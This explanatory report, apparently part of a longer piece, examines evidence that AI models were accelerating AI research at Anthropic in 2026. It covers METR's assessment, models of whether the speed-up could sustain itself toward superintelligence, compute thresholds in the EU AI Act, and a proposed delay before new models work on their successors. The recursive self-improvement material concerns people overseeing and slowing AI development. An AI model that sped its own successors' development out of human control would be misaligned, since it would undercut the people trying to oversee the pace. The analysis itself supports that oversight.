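The most direct evidence about the whole cycle comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below two.

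The pace of AI development at Anthropic now seems to have roughly doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The researchers examined scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

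METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason for the current speed-up, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included models from other laboratories. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could also fit one large jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting change therefore depends on the unreleased models. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-specified tasks, which are the easiest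 to train for.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

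On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

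*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers would have to work at much more than double their speed for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation.

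Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

pace of new methods = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same experimental compute, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. She puts the range at 4 to 9 because METR's estimates are uncertain, then raises her rough guess to 10 because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

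Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the polls are weak support for that figure. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence earlier in the year, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the wording and people's poor record of judging such gains, and the informal polls may well have similar problems.

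Cotra's formula also puts no ceiling on the speed-up, unlike Amdahl's law. If labour becomes ten times faster, new methods arrive 3.2 times as fast under her formula. Under Amdahl's law, if labour takes up half the time, they arrive 1.8 times as fast, and can never arrive more than twice as fast. Which is closer to the truth depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this, which they describe as inconclusive.

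### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

A laboratory can double its speed without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers, the compute and the other outside inputs stopped growing. METR's finding doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's compute and staff were both still growing.

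Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research compares how fast methods improve with how fast research effort grows. Assuming that both grow about 3-fold a year, the return is 1. The index rises 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, so each point must raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so using it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

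They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. To get this figure, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in another survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is probably getting stronger.

This conclusion depends on the disputed rate at which methods improve. Replacing their 3-fold with higher estimates lowers the bar:

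| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, a gain of 9% would be enough. But 9% is probably too high, because it assumes a fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold gain also applies to people's work rather than to research as a whole. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. That is less than the gain needed in any row of the table.

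Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, estimating that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. However, he wrote this before METR's report, and the polls in it suggest a rapid change. Employees reported twice the productivity gain with the best internal model that they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the new model was less than about five index points better, a doubling of their productivity would be a gain of more than 15% per point, although this again counts only labour and relies on employees' self-reports.

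METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each improvement keeps making the next one easier, and there are reasons to doubt that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others. Some parts, such as how fully the software uses each processor, have a natural limit. If AI improves only parts like these, progress speeds up and then slows.

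They also think an acceleration is more likely on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, than on others. A model could then get rapidly better at improving training programs without getting much better at running a business. This fits METR's evidence, which is also mostly about well-specified tasks. Faster progress could also have other causes. Epoch AI analyzed public benchmarks and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and that reasoning models seemed to explain it.

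It is unclear how far the speed-up extends beyond Anthropic. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, quotes Google's leaders as saying that AI is already speeding up the company's training and releases. But Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its research AI does or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. They also found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda.

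The best-supported speed-up therefore comes from capable models helping researchers at one of the best-funded laboratories. There is much less evidence that cheaper training has sped up frontier development by letting more people build models.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and puts additional duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As training gets more efficient, a capability that is above that line today will fall below it. Here is how much compute the same capability would need after four years:

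| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fraction needed after four years | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1/81 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 1/1,296 | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| 16-fold | 1/65,536 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

On H100 processors at 35% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations take about 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. One eighty-first as many operations would cost about $200,000, even if processors get no cheaper. The lower rows are less reliable because they assume a fast rate continues well beyond the years in which anyone has measured it.

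A strong model can already fall below the threshold. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours come to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Turning V3 into R1, which voters rated about level with OpenAI's o1, took only about 5% more GPU-hours. The count also excludes any compute that went into stronger models whose outputs a developer trained on.

Pilz and colleagues defend oversight of the largest users of compute on different grounds. They accept that capabilities spread, but expect the best-funded developers to reach new and dangerous ones first. A rule covering those developers gives the government early warning and time to test the models, share information and build defences before others catch up. They claim only that this addresses the most severe risks for a time. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that others catch up on cyber tasks in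 four to seven months.

Compute also has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can't test capabilities until they have a model. Under the Act, the European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can use other criteria to designate a model that falls below it.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to cover only the largest training runs, and these keep growing 4- to 5-fold a year, the threshold should rise to between 2.6 × 10²⁷ and 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four years. If the aim is to cover every model with today's dangerous capabilities, and the compute needed to reach them falls 3-fold a year, the threshold should fall to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period. The lower threshold would also cover many small developers whose models pose little risk,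 so compute is better for identifying frontier models than for measuring danger.

A training threshold doesn't measure how much AI contributes to research either. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. A company could speed up its research a great deal this way without making any single training run bigger.

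Some newer proposals therefore try to slow the cycle. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes an essay of 30 November in which Dario Amodei says that Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model away from research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a wait that long would exceed some of the gaps between them.

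Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that the plan puts too much trust in the regulator and that large laboratories would end up writing the rules. The delay would also do little to stop followers from catching up, since a follower that copies known methods doesn't need the newest model for its research.
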